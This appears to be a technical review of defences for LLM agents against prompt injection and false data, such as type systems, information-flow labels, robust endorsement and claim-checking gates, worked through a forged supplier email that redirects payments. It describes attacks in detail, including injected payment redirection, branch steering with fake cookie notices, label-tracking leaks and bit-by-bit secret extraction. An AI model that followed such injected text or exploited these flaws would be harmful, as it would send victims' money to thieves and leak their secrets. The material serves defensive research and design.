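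In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer defines a type called `Trusted` and hides its constructor, so the agent can get a trusted entry only by fetching it from DBLP. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only trusted entries. The agent can still sort and filter entries freely, but a program that would add an invented entry doesn't pass the type checker.

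Zhou and colleagues compared this agent with an ordinary one that had a web search tool, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both. Over 100 tasks, the ordinary agent got the authors, year or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. The typed agent made no such errors in 925 citations, because software can copy a DBLP entry exactly. Harlow Paper's scanned invoice has no equivalent entry to copy, so its details could become `Trusted` only after the telephone call, as with `ConfirmedAccount`.

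They also prove that if a language's type system guarantees a property for every program it accepts, the property still holds when those programs call a model. The proof replaces each call with ordinary code that asks the model for a program, checks it and runs it. The proof assumes nothing about how well the model behaves, but it needs a type system without loopholes. Standard Haskell has a few, and a compiler setting called Safe Haskell removes them. The same restrictions apply when the model's program calls a model in turn, and that program can add restrictions but not remove any.

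### An unsafe write that fails during the run

Types alone can't tell ELBA who influenced a particular email, so for that it uses LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. LIO gives each running computation a current label, which records who may see the data it has read and which sources influenced that data. In this example from Zhou and colleagues, the program fetches a web page and tries to write the contents somewhere that requires the user's own authority:

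```haskell
badWrite = do
  content <- httpGet "http://phony.com/data"   -- label now includes phony.com
  writeToUser content                          -- error
```

The program passes the type checker because both operations are allowed and their types fit. It fails on the last line, when LIO compares the current label with the one the destination requires, so nothing is written. A plan that read Harlow Paper's email and then tried to change the register would fail in the same place.

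LIO can also run part of a program in isolation and return the result in a sealed wrapper, without changing the main program's label. This gives the same separation as Willison's dual-model design, but the model that reads untrusted text can keep its tools. After reading an invoice, the model could still look up the matching purchase order, but the label check would block an attempt to change the register.

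Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's simulated Slack tasks. All four models resisted every ordinary attack even without the label policies, so to test whether the policies helped, the researchers simulated a worst case. Whenever a model read an injection, they replaced its instructions with the attacker's text. Between 16% and 42% of injections succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. However, the policies also reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

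### A branch the program never takes

Zhou and colleagues chose LIO partly because other researchers had already proved its tracking sound. A tracker written for one agent can miss a flow that looks impossible to miss. Suppose the agent's plan contains these lines, and the email is untrusted:

```
1  pay_now = True
2  wait = True
3  if email.category == "final notice": wait = False
4  if wait: pay_now = False
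5  if pay_now: pay("Harlow Paper", register.account_number)
```

The email determines whether the agent pays. The tracker knows to mark a variable as untrusted if it changes inside a branch that depends on the email. This is what it records:

| Line | The email is a final notice | The email is a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Both variables are true and trusted | Both variables are true and trusted |
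| 3 | `wait` becomes false and untrusted | Nothing changes |
| 4 | Nothing changes, so `pay_now` stays true and trusted | `pay_now` becomes false and stays trusted |
| 5 | The agent pays | The agent does not pay |

In the left-hand column, the email caused line 4 to do nothing, so `pay_now` is still true. But the tracker updates a label only when a line changes a variable, so `pay_now` keeps its trusted label and the payment goes through.

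J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found it in CaMeL's tracking. Their example reveals whether a secret bank balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan before anyone reads the email, so an attacker would struggle to get these exact lines into it. But honest programmers often write code that sets a default and changes it under certain conditions, which can have the same structure.

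They also found a simpler flaw, in which CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a plan had inserted it into a piece of quoted text. A plan that formatted Harlow Paper's new number this way could have removed the label meant to keep the number out of the register.

One remedy for the untaken branch is to stop the program whenever it tries to change a trusted variable inside a branch that untrusted data controls. With a final notice, the plan above would stop at line 3, before any payment, but with a reminder it would run to the end.

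### A small language with labels throughout

Garby and colleagues build this rule into the LLMbda calculus, a small formal language for agents. A calculus in this sense has only a few kinds of expression and an exact rule for running each one, so researchers can prove things about every possible program in it.

Every value has a label. `[]` means trusted and public, `["U"]` untrusted, `["S"]` secret, and `["U", "S"]` both untrusted and secret. The conversation with the model also has a label, which combines the labels of everything the program has sent, and the model's replies inherit it. If a reply is code, the code runs under that label, so everything it computes gets the label too.

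The main operations are:

| Expression | What it does |
|---|---|
| `@p` | Sends the prompt `p` and returns the model's reply |
| `fork e` | Runs `e` in a copy of the conversation, then restores the original |
| `clear` | Empties the conversation |
| `assert l v` | Stops the program unless the label of `v` is at or below `l` |
| `endorse l v` | Returns `v` with the level of trust given by `l` |

The supplier agent's plan could look like this:

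```
let email  = ["U"]: latest_email in
let number = fork (let _ = clear in @("Find the new account number: " + email)) in
let _      = assert [] number in
set_account "Harlow Paper" number
```

The second line serves the same purpose as a quarantined model. It copies the conversation, empties the copy and asks about the email there, so the email's text never enters the main conversation, which stays trusted. The reply is untrusted, and the third line stops the program before it can change the register. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their design, whereas here a programmer can use it where needed.

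Values in this language never change after a program creates them, so only the conversation can cause the untaken-branch leak. A program stops if it tries to add a message to a trusted conversation inside a branch that depends on untrusted data.

A programmer has to write `endorse` to let the number through. A reviewer can search for that word and question each use, which is harder in a system where some untrusted values pass because they are classed as harmless under a policy. Endorsement changes only the trust part of a label, so a secret number stays secret after it is endorsed.

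### The noninterference theorem

The main theorem is about noninterference, the property that some inputs have no effect on some results. For programs that do not use `endorse`, it guarantees that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the chances of any trusted result, except by making the program less or more likely to finish. Garby and colleagues call this termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI:

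```
TIPNI(m):   if  C₀ ∼ₘ C₁  and  e₀ ∼ₘ e₁
            then  ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ  ⌣  ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

Theorem:    TIPNI(m) holds for every label m
```

- `m` is the label of an imagined observer, who sees only values whose labels are at or below `m`. To ask about trust, choose an `m` that lets the observer see trusted values only.
- `C₀` and `C₁` are two conversations at the start of a run, and `e₀` and `e₁` are two programs, including their input data.
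- `∼ₘ` means that two things look the same to the observer. The programs might be identical except that one contains a real email and the other a forged one.
- `pc` is the label of the program's current position.
- `⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ` gives the probability of each final outcome, counting outcomes as one if the observer can't tell them apart. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the program never finishes, whether because it loops forever or because a check stops it.
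- `⌣` means compatible. Two sets of probabilities, μ and ν, are compatible if there is a third set, ω, that is at least as large as both for every outcome and still adds up to no more than 1.

Suppose a program's trusted result is either "pay" or "wait". With an honest email, it ends in "pay" 70% of the time and "wait" 30%. Consider two possible effects of a forged email:

| Effect of the forged email | Pay | Wait | Never finishes | Smallest possible total for ω |
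|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program sometimes stops | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% + 30% = 100%, so the theorem allows it |
| The program pays more often | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% + 30% = 120%, so the theorem rules it out |

"Termination-insensitive" refers to the exception in the first row. An attacker may be able to make the program stop, and someone who notices whether it stopped may learn something about the data. Garby and colleagues show that this effect is limited, because half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities can't exceed the average chance of not finishing. In the first row both figures are 5%. If both programs always finish, their probabilities must be identical.

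One stopped run may reveal only a yes or a no, but repeated runs can reveal more. After a failure, CaMeL asks for a new plan in a loop written in ordinary Python, outside the tracker. An attacker who could steer the loop might learn one bit of a secret on each attempt, so 27 attempts would be enough for an eight-digit account number. LLMbda avoids this by tracking the loop as well. But the theorem covers only one run at a time, so a company that automatically restarted a stopped agent could reintroduce the leak.

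The theorem is probabilistic because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It compares the chances of each result, so it doesn't guarantee that two particular runs will agree. An agent could wait after an honest email and pay after a forged one purely by chance.

A second theorem covers programs that do use `endorse`. It guarantees that secrets cannot affect public results, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses, with the same exception for programs that don't finish. It does not give a similar guarantee about trust, because the purpose of endorsing is to change what counts as trusted.

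### What the proofs in Lean cover

Garby and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every logical step. The proofs rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking every step matters for a tracker because its mistakes tend to occur in unusual combinations of features, like the two branches above, which testing and careful reading are likely to miss.

A proof about a design doesn't rule out mistakes in the program that implements it. Here, the interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and a third theorem shows that its results have exactly the probabilities the rules give. The proof doesn't cover the code that sends prompts over the network, which the theorem treats as a source of replies whose probabilities depend only on the conversation so far. That assumption would fail if a model provider secretly carried information from one request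 to the next.

The company also has to label its data correctly when the data enters the program. Like Microsoft's version of FIDES, LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted, and the proofs can't reveal a missing label. Every tool that changes the register needs its own `assert`. A model that writes plans may also use `endorse` too freely unless the surrounding software restricts it. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the language prevents this.

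None of the theorems covers whether a value is true, so a number misread from the company's own signed contract would still count as trusted. The Rust version has the same problem if an employee mishears a digit on the telephone, because `confirm` compares the proposal with whatever the employee typed.

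## Deciding when an untrusted value may be trusted

Most of what the supplier agent needs to know arrives by email, so a gate that never trusted anything from outside would stop it doing much of its job. Costa and colleagues measured this loss on AgentDojo's banking tasks, without any attacks. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the tasks, but only 37.5% when a policy blocked consequential actions after the agent had read untrusted text. Garby and colleagues ran the same tasks with GPT-5.2, and CaMeL completed 66.7% without its policies and 37.5% with them.

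Endorsement is the controlled exception, a recorded decision to trust an untrusted value. The gate endorses 40718265 when it writes that number to the register after the telephone call. Garby and colleagues' agent, using Qwen3.7-plus, succeeded in 36 of 48 runs when its plans could endorse values and in 30 of 48 when they could not, but a difference that small could be chance. Their theorem about endorsement covers only the leaking of secrets, so a designer still has to decide which values deserve trust.

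### Limiting the answer to a short list

FIDES and LLMbda can both trust an answer drawn from an untrusted email if the answer must come from a short list, because an attacker who controls the email can choose among the listed values but can't add one.

Suppose the company sorts emails under eight tags, and the agent puts the tag in the subject line of an automatic acknowledgement. An attacker can forge an email that gets tagged "reminder" instead of "invoice". Influencing which of the eight tags is chosen gives the attacker at most three bits of influence (log₂ 8 = 3), and the worst result is a misfiled email and an odd subject line.

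In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The privileged model sees only one bit, a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, a second query copies the time and participants into a hidden variable, which goes straight to the calendar. The one-bit limit covers the decision to create an event, but the email's sender still supplies the details. Costa and colleagues left the software that enforces answer types out of their AgentDojo tests, so FIDES's good results there are not evidence about this safeguard.

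The list of permitted answers has to be fixed before the program runs, because text in an email might otherwise add an entry. The limit on information also has to apply to all the answers combined, because a program could extract an account number one digit at a time. With ten permitted answers to each question, each answer carries only about 3.3 bits, but eight answers are enough for an attacker to specify any eight-digit account number.

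### One bit can choose a harmful branch

The number of bits shows how many outcomes an attacker can choose among, but not how bad the worst one is. Consider this plan:

```
failed = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Did our last payment fail?", email, output=YesNo)
if failed:
    pay("Harlow Paper", register.account_number, 18400)
```

The yes-or-no answer carries one bit, compared with three for a choice among the eight tags. But a dishonest supplier that writes "yes, it failed" gets paid £18,400 twice, and a policy that trusts every yes-or-no answer would allow the second payment.

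Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) raise this objection in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* against earlier designs for computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. One such design is CaMeL-CUA, from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). As in CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan and its branches in advance. At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another quarantined call returns true or false for a condition such as "a cookie banner is visible".

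Foerster and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit those answers, an attack they call branch steering. The attacker draws a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the quarantined model reports a cookie notice, the agent follows its plan exactly and clicks on the fake as it would on a real one, and the browser opens the attacker's website.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tested branch steering attacks on tasks ranging from bank transfers to changes in medication doses (*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, 2026). The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a dual-model agent, so separating the models hardly helped.

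Zingrillo and colleagues' own system, COBRA, limits what each branch may do. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, a trusted model writes the plan and lists the websites, tools and values that each branch may use. Software then checks the agent's outgoing web requests and tool calls, because it can't tell from a click alone whether the click opens a tab or sends money. No attack succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of the dual-model agent's performance on ordinary tasks. However, they counted an attack as successful only if the action broke the branch's limits, so a harmful action within those limits would not have counted.

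In the payment plan, the branch could require the bank's own record to show that the first payment failed. The email's answer would then only prompt the agent to check that record, so a false answer would not trigger the branch.

### Keeping the value out of its own test

A short list can't hold every package name, web address or account number, so these values need a test. Seip and colleagues explain that asking another model whether a value looks right is unsafe, because an attacker could put text in the value itself to persuade that model. Suppose a user wants the Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post names `termcolor`. An attacker could replace that name with one beginning `this-is-the-right-package`.

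Under robust endorsement, an untrusted value may determine whether it passes a test, but it must not influence what the test expects or how the test works. The principle comes from research on secrecy by Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers in 2001, which they developed further with Andrei Sabelfeld in 2006. In that research, an attacker must not be able to influence which secrets a program releases.

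SA-CUA, the agent that Seip and colleagues built, applies the principle in two steps:

1. A component that never sees the candidate value works out what to expect, using trusted sources only. The expectation can be one value, a short list or a pattern.
2. Ordinary code puts both into a standard format and checks whether the candidate matches. No model gives an opinion.

In one test, a user asked for a text-editor plugin, and a forum thread linked to a copy under the name `tpepe`. The model's knowledge pointed to a different account. A first check against GitHub, the site that hosts the plugin, failed, but a second confirmed the real author, `tpope`, and the agent installed the genuine plugin. An attacker can make such a check fail, but can't get a chosen value accepted without also controlling a trusted source.

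Garby and colleagues address another way untrusted data can gain influence. Suppose the agent endorses a passage from an email and gives it to the model that writes plans. The resulting plan counts as trusted, so any endorsement inside it takes effect, including one for 59103344. Their remedy is a restricted endorsement function that marks every value it endorses and stops the program on any attempt to endorse a marked value again. Model-written code can endorse values only through this function. They have not yet formally defined what the restriction guarantees.

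### Testing a changed account number

SA-CUA could not have approved Harlow Paper's new number by itself. In one test task, a user asked it to send $100 to a shop, using the shop's correct account number. The number appeared only on an untrusted page, so SA-CUA had nothing to compare it with and did not pay. The unprotected agent completed the task. Seip and colleagues conclude that no agent can complete such a task safely.

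The telephone call gives the company the missing source. To make the call a robust test, the gate can hide the new number from the employee who makes it:

1. The gate holds the number from the email and creates a task for an employee. The task shows the supplier's name and the telephone number already on file, but not the new account number.
2. The employee asks Harlow Paper whether it has changed banks and, if so, to read out the new number, and then types in what they hear.
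3. Code removes any spaces or hyphens and compares all eight digits.

| Number the model read | What Harlow Paper says on the telephone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40718265 | 40718265 | Accept |
| 40778265, a misreading | 40718265 | Keep on hold and reread the scan |
| 59103344, from a forged email | It has not changed banks | Reject |

An employee who can see 40778265 while listening may hear the digits they expect, or may read the number out and ask if it's right to save time. If they can't see it, a misheard digit will cause a mismatch unless the model made the same mistake.

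The email must not influence any other part of the test either, such as who makes the call. Even then, the test fails if the attacker works at Harlow Paper or answers its phone.

### Deciding which parts of a screen to trust

A supplier agent that uses webmail has to find trusted information on a page that mixes the site's own buttons with text from outsiders. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) mask the untrusted regions before the privileged model sees the page. Ideally, the website's owner marks those regions. The researchers assume the owner is honest, and found that 15–30 rules per site were enough to mark the regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. A quarantined model answers questions about the masked regions, but only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list.

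SA-CUA covers the whole page and reveals only what a rule marks as trusted, so a missing rule hides a useful button instead of exposing the agent to an attack. A region is untrusted if anyone except the site's operator can change what it displays. For example, a message's timestamp is untrusted because the sender chooses when to send the message, but the printed word "Received" beside it is trusted.

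A language model writes the rules from the accessibility tree, the description of on-screen elements that software provides for screen readers. The model first receives each element's type and position in the tree without the text, so an attacker's words can't reach it at that stage. It then receives the text for a final check, in which it can delete rules but not add any.

On 160 screens that Seip and colleagues labelled by hand, the rules hid all the untrusted free text, but also 62% or 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules. Model-written rules in the style of Nikolić and colleagues hid only about 5% of the trusted elements but left 37% or 44% of the untrusted free text visible. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier system because it used SA-CUA's broader definition of untrusted content and had no labels from site owners.

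As an exception, SA-CUA shows the privileged model prices, dates and similar short values from outsiders, because they are too limited to contain an instruction. A false amount or due date on an invoice could therefore reach the model untested. A payment agent should keep these values hidden until the gate has checked them.

### How much work SA-CUA completes

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with CaMeL-CUA and an unprotected agent. These are the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planning model:

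| Test set | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, CaMeL-CUA | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tasks that don't depend on the planted text | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| 65 tasks where a planted instruction poses as a necessary step | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 tasks where the attacker plants a false value | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
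| 36 desktop tasks without attacks | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 website tasks without attacks | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL-CUA or SA-CUA. In the second row, SA-CUA was helped by receiving a clearer instruction whenever the original was too vague to test a value against. But even on the tasks that described the goal clearly from the start without naming the exact value, it completed 83.3%, compared with 9.0% for CaMeL-CUA.

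Hiding the screen seems to provide most of the protection. When Seip and colleagues removed the endorsement tests and the action checks, and let the quarantined model's answers through, only 3.8% of the false-value attacks succeeded. The original instructions were still hidden, so an attacker could influence the agent only through those answers.

The results are less encouraging for email, where SA-CUA completed 8% of the tasks in Thunderbird with Qwen3.8-27B and 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna. Some of these tasks required collecting invoices from named suppliers, and the agent often ran out of steps or couldn't endorse the values it needed.

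Robust endorsement is suited to attacks like the one in a Thunderbird test, where a user asks the agent to send a sales report to a colleague, Lisa Wong, and the inbox contains messages from her real address and from an impostor's. The unprotected agent replied to the impostor. SA-CUA took Wong's address from a contact book and used software to reveal only the message from that exact address. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, fell for 2 of 10 hard attacks, both emails from lookalike senders, and Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten.

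SA-CUA's guarantee depends on its trusted sources. The user lists trusted websites and email contacts in advance, and Seip and colleagues assume that none of these is compromised. They also trust the planning model's knowledge and use GitHub as a reference, even though anyone can publish there. The attacker in Harlow Paper's mailbox breaks the assumption about contacts. SA-CUA would treat the sender as genuine but still not accept the account number on the sender's word, because its endorsement of a sender doesn't cover what the sender writes.

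### When to ask the user

If no trusted source is available, a system can ask a person. Nikolić and colleagues let the quarantined model return free text if the user approved it first. This recovered all the performance their agent had lost on a set of GitLab tasks.

Approval helps only if the person has evidence the agent lacks. An employee who sees "Approve 59103344 for Harlow Paper?" above the forged email has only the evidence the model had. A useful request would show the old and new numbers, the message the new one came from, the pending £18,400 payment, and the result of the telephone call. The approval should apply only to that number for that supplier.

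If a plan needs an important value that neither the request nor an authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it before the agent has read any untrusted content. The user then has to supply the value instead of approving one on the screen. This doesn't help if they copy the value from an untrusted email.

SA-CUA also asks its questions at the start. It rejects a request such as "follow the instructions on screen" and asks the user to be more specific, because it would have nothing to check those instructions against. It would reject "Do what Harlow Paper's email asks" for the same reason.

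People who are often asked for approval may start to give it without reading the requests. Costa and colleagues and Seip and colleagues both warn about this, and the latter cite a 2009 article by Steven Furnell and Kerry-Lynn Thomson on "security fatigue". Neither group measured how often users of an agent approve false values, so the size of the problem is unknown. The number of requests could be large. SA-CUA's successful runs averaged 1.9 attempts to endorse something. At that rate, an agent that handled forty emails a day and asked a person about every attempt would ask 76 questions a day.

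Garby and colleagues argue that a request can count as approval. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the user has chosen to trust the account number in that file. By this reasoning, an employee who asks the agent to update Harlow Paper's bank details from its latest email has approved whatever number the email contains, including 59103344. A company can reasonably let employees delegate small decisions this way, but its rule for bank details should apply regardless of what an employee asks for.

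Asking a person to confirm a value is still the right rule when that person is the authority on the answer. For example, only the company can decide whether to pay an invoice early. These requests should also be rare enough that people read them.

| Value | What happens if it is wrong | What can make it trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for an acknowledgement | An email goes to the wrong folder | A choice from a fixed list |
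| Summary of an email for an employee to read | The employee may be misled | Nothing; show it with its source and keep it untrusted |
| Yes or no to "Did the last payment fail?" | The company pays twice | The bank's record |
| Email address for a reply containing prices | A stranger learns the prices | An exact match with the company's contact list |
| Supplier's new account number | The payment goes to a thief | An exact match with the number the supplier reads out on a call to its old telephone number |
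| Decision to pay an invoice early | The company has less cash than it planned | Confirmation from an employee with authority to decide |
| Instruction in an email, such as "send all payments to one account" | Every later payment may go astray | Nothing; an employee must make a new request, and each value in it needs its own test |

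## Setting rules for whether a claim is correct

Harlow Paper is entitled to state its own invoice total, but the model can still misread £18,400 as £13,400. Calling the supplier to check every field is impractical, so the gate needs easier ways to test whether a claim is correct. The table ranks the available tests by how much they usually add to the model's first reading, from least to most.

| Test | What it adds | An error it catches | An error it misses |
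|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | A measure of how stable its answer is | It reads a blurred digit as 1 three times and as 7 twice | It reads the digit as 7 every time |
| Check the format | Knowledge of which values are possible | An account number with seven digits | 59103344, which has eight |
| Compare with the source passage | A second look at the document | A due date that appears nowhere in the email | 59103344, which the forged email does contain |
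| Calculate | Other values that have to fit | A total of £13,400 when the invoice lines add up to £18,400 | A forged invoice whose lines add up |
| Consult an independent source | An observation somebody else made | An invoice for 90 boxes when the warehouse counted 80 | 59103344 on a website that copied it from the attacker |
| Ask a person | Whatever evidence the person can get | Harlow Paper reads out a different number on the telephone | An employee compares 59103344 with the forged email and finds that it matches |

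Human review comes last only because a person can go and get new evidence.

The low rank of repetition has some support from Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, who had GPT-4o extract fields from real business invoices. It got 26.6% of them wrong. Kumar then compared several confidence scores by the error rate among accepted fields, averaged over every possible cut-off:

| Confidence score | Average error among accepted fields |
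|---|---|
| Probabilities the model gave its own output | 14.5% |
| Agreement among five repeated readings | 13.8% |
| Trained classifier using the model's probabilities | 7.6% |
| Trained classifier using text-recognition software | 7.9% |
| Trained classifier using all signals from one reading | 6.5% |
| The same, plus a differently structured second reading | 4.3% |

Repeating the same reading five times used five times as much compute as one reading and barely helped. The second reading in the last row helped more because it worked differently. The first prompt asked for each field by name, which can lead a model to invent a missing value, while the second asked the model to list whatever values it found, which can lead it to overlook inconspicuous ones. However, much of the improvement in the table came from training a classifier, and the test had only 267 fields.

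Repetition also fails to catch errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and tests for them with 15 extra samples. If the model always reads Harlow Paper's blurred 1 as a 7, more readings will only make the incorrect 40778265 seem more reliable.

### ConsistencyGate's five support scores

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, combined repetition with a comparison against the source. Their gate works in four steps:

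1. A model extracts a claim, such as "Harlow Paper allows thirty days for payment".
2. The gate finds the passage or stored notes that should support the claim.
3. It asks a model to rate that support from 0 to 1, without using outside knowledge. A 0 means no support or a contradiction, 0.5 means ambiguous or partial support, and 1 means full support.
4. It repeats the question until it has five ratings, averages them, and accepts the claim if the average is at least 0.7.

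```
score = (s1 + s2 + s3 + s4 + s5) / 5
accept if score ≥ 0.7
```

Ratings of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.76, so the gate would accept that claim.

Zhang and Li tested the gate on three sets of claims, half of them false. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 true facts from ten long conversations, each paired with a version that changes one detail, such as the country someone moved from. MSC-Contam has 41 such pairs from shorter chats. MemContam has 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims about five short invented passages. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, the results were:

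| Set | Contamination without the gate | Contamination with the gate | Admission recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Contam | 50% | 34.1% | 0.58 |
| MSC-Contam | 50% | 36.7% | 0.93 |
| MemContam | 50% | 1.2% | 1.00 |

Contamination is the share of stored claims that are false, and admission recall is the share of true claims the gate accepts. Three other models left less contamination on LoCoMo-Contam, between 18.9% and 29.7%, but still accepted only 52–68% of the true claims. The gate tended to reject facts that the conversation stated indirectly. For example, it gave "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" a score of 0 because the memory mentioned it only in a longer sentence about something else.

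Zhang and Li treat the 1.2% as an upper bound on how well the gate can work and warn against reading it as a forecast. The MemContam passages are short and unambiguous, and a model from the same family as the checker wrote the claims. One way of making a claim false was to append a clause saying it was incorrect.

The two conversation sets have a different problem. Before each test, the researchers put the correct version of every fact into memory without passing it through the gate. The agent could then answer later questions correctly even if the gate had rejected the true claim. Its answers therefore don't show how much harm rejecting true claims would do in real use. Preloading also gave the gate a correct record to compare with each false claim. The supplier register has no such record when a supplier changes banks, because it still lists the old account number.

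Here too, rating each claim repeatedly reduced contamination only slightly. On MemContam, with a threshold that rose as the memory filled up, contamination was 6.9% with one rating per claim and 5.6% with ten. With five ratings per claim, raising a fixed threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut contamination from 5.5% to 1.2%.

### When only one claim in twenty is false

A register in which half of all new claims were false would already be seriously unreliable. Estimating how the gate would perform at a lower error rate requires knowing the share of false claims it accepts. The LoCoMo-Contam results correspond to accepting 29 of the 50 true claims and 15 of the 50 false ones, since 15 of the 44 accepted claims is 34.1%. The gate therefore accepted about 30% of the false claims.

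Let *q* be the share of candidates that are false, *f* the share of false claims that pass, and *r* the admission recall. Then:

```
contamination = f·q / (f·q + r·(1 − q))

with q = 0.05:  0.30 × 0.05 / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.58 × 0.95)  ≈  2.7%
```

The same calculation for 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, gives:

| | No gate | Rates from LoCoMo-Contam | Rates from MSC-Contam |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 50 | 15 | 27 |
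| True claims accepted | 950 | 551 | 880 |
| True claims turned away | 0 | 399 | 70 |
| Contamination | 5.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

At the LoCoMo-Contam rates, contamination falls only from 5% to 2.7%, and the gate rejects 42% of the true claims, or about eleven for every false claim it rejects. If it holds rejected claims instead of discarding them, employees have 434 to review, of which 35 are false.

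This arithmetic assumes that the gate's rates stay the same when false claims are rarer and arise naturally, which may not be true. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tested model-based checks on 391 notes that memory systems had written in the ordinary way. The earlier conversations did not support 78 of the notes, but the checks accepted 59–89% of those 78, depending on the model and the method.

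Using Qwen3-30B-A3B and only the passages each note cited, the check accepted 84.6% of the unsupported notes and 90.4% of the supported ones. Filtering this way would lower the unsupported share of the memory from 19.9% to 18.9%. An unsupported note isn't always false, and the reference labels also came from models, but the result suggests planted errors are easier to spot than a model's own.

Liu and Zhao also found a cause of wrong rejections. Nearly 60% of the notes whose citations didn't support them had support elsewhere in the earlier conversations. Showing the model Gemma-4-31B more of the history raised its acceptance of such notes from 58.0% to 95.5%. In the register, a due date of 31 July may depend on both an invoice and an earlier email granting an extension, so a gate that sees only the invoice will reject it.

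More passages also give a model more material to combine wrongly. One email might say that Harlow Paper plans to change banks in July, and another might give the new account number. Both emails are true, but neither supports the claim that the new account is already open. Splitting a claim into parts and checking each one did not consistently reduce wrong acceptances, and asking a model to check extra true details could make it reject valid notes.

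### Does a model's approval count as evidence?

Suppose the company gives its agent a tool called "account checker". The tool sends the email to a second language model, which replies that the new number looks valid. The agent's log stores this reply as a tool result, in the same form as an answer from the bank's database.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, use the term "semantic laundering" for this kind of promotion, where a claim gains standing by crossing a trusted interface although nothing new supports it. By their definition, a step adds support only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule of inference that somebody has validated independently. They sort tools accordingly:

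- An **observer**, such as a database query or a sensor, reports on the outside world.
- A **computation**, such as a program that adds up invoice lines, derives results from existing observations.
- A **generator**, such as a language model, produces further claims, which the system should never file as observations.

Romanchuk and Bondar's main theorem rests on three assumptions: a system treats the agent's statements and tool results as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model-generated statements affect which claims it accepts. In such a system, they argue, circular justification is inevitable. The agent makes a claim, a model wrapped in a tool endorses it, and the system counts the endorsement as an observation supporting the claim. Using a better model as the tool does not remove the circularity. They offer this as an argument about design and report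 no measurements.

ConsistencyGate's results count against the broad version of this argument. At the LoCoMo-Contam rates, a true claim is about 1.9 times as likely to pass as a false one (0.58 ÷ 0.30), so a pass nearly doubles the odds that a claim is true. Some of that gain may come from the preloaded facts, which gave the gate extra evidence. But on MemContam, the model had only the original passage and still rejected nearly all the false claims. When a language model compares a claim with its source, the result is evidence about whether they match, as long as the error rate of such comparisons is known.

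The narrower version is better supported. Rereading the forged email gives a model no more information about who owns account 59103344. For the naturally written notes in Liu and Zhao's test, the same ratio was only about 1.07 (90.4 ÷ 84.6), so a pass provided very little evidence. The gate should therefore record a pass as "a model found this consistent with the email", include the model's measured error rates, and keep it separate from confirmation by the supplier.

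### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking several models to check a claim adds less evidence than the same number of independent checks would, because models from different companies tend to go wrong on the same cases. If each check doubles the odds that a claim is true, five independent checks would multiply the odds by 32.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten judges, made from five open models with two styles of prompt each. The judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation:

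```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

ten open-model judges:    10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206)  ≈  3.5
three frontier judges:     3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)   ≈  1.4
```

The frontier judges were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as models within Google's Gemini family (0.40), so using different providers hardly helped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated judge.

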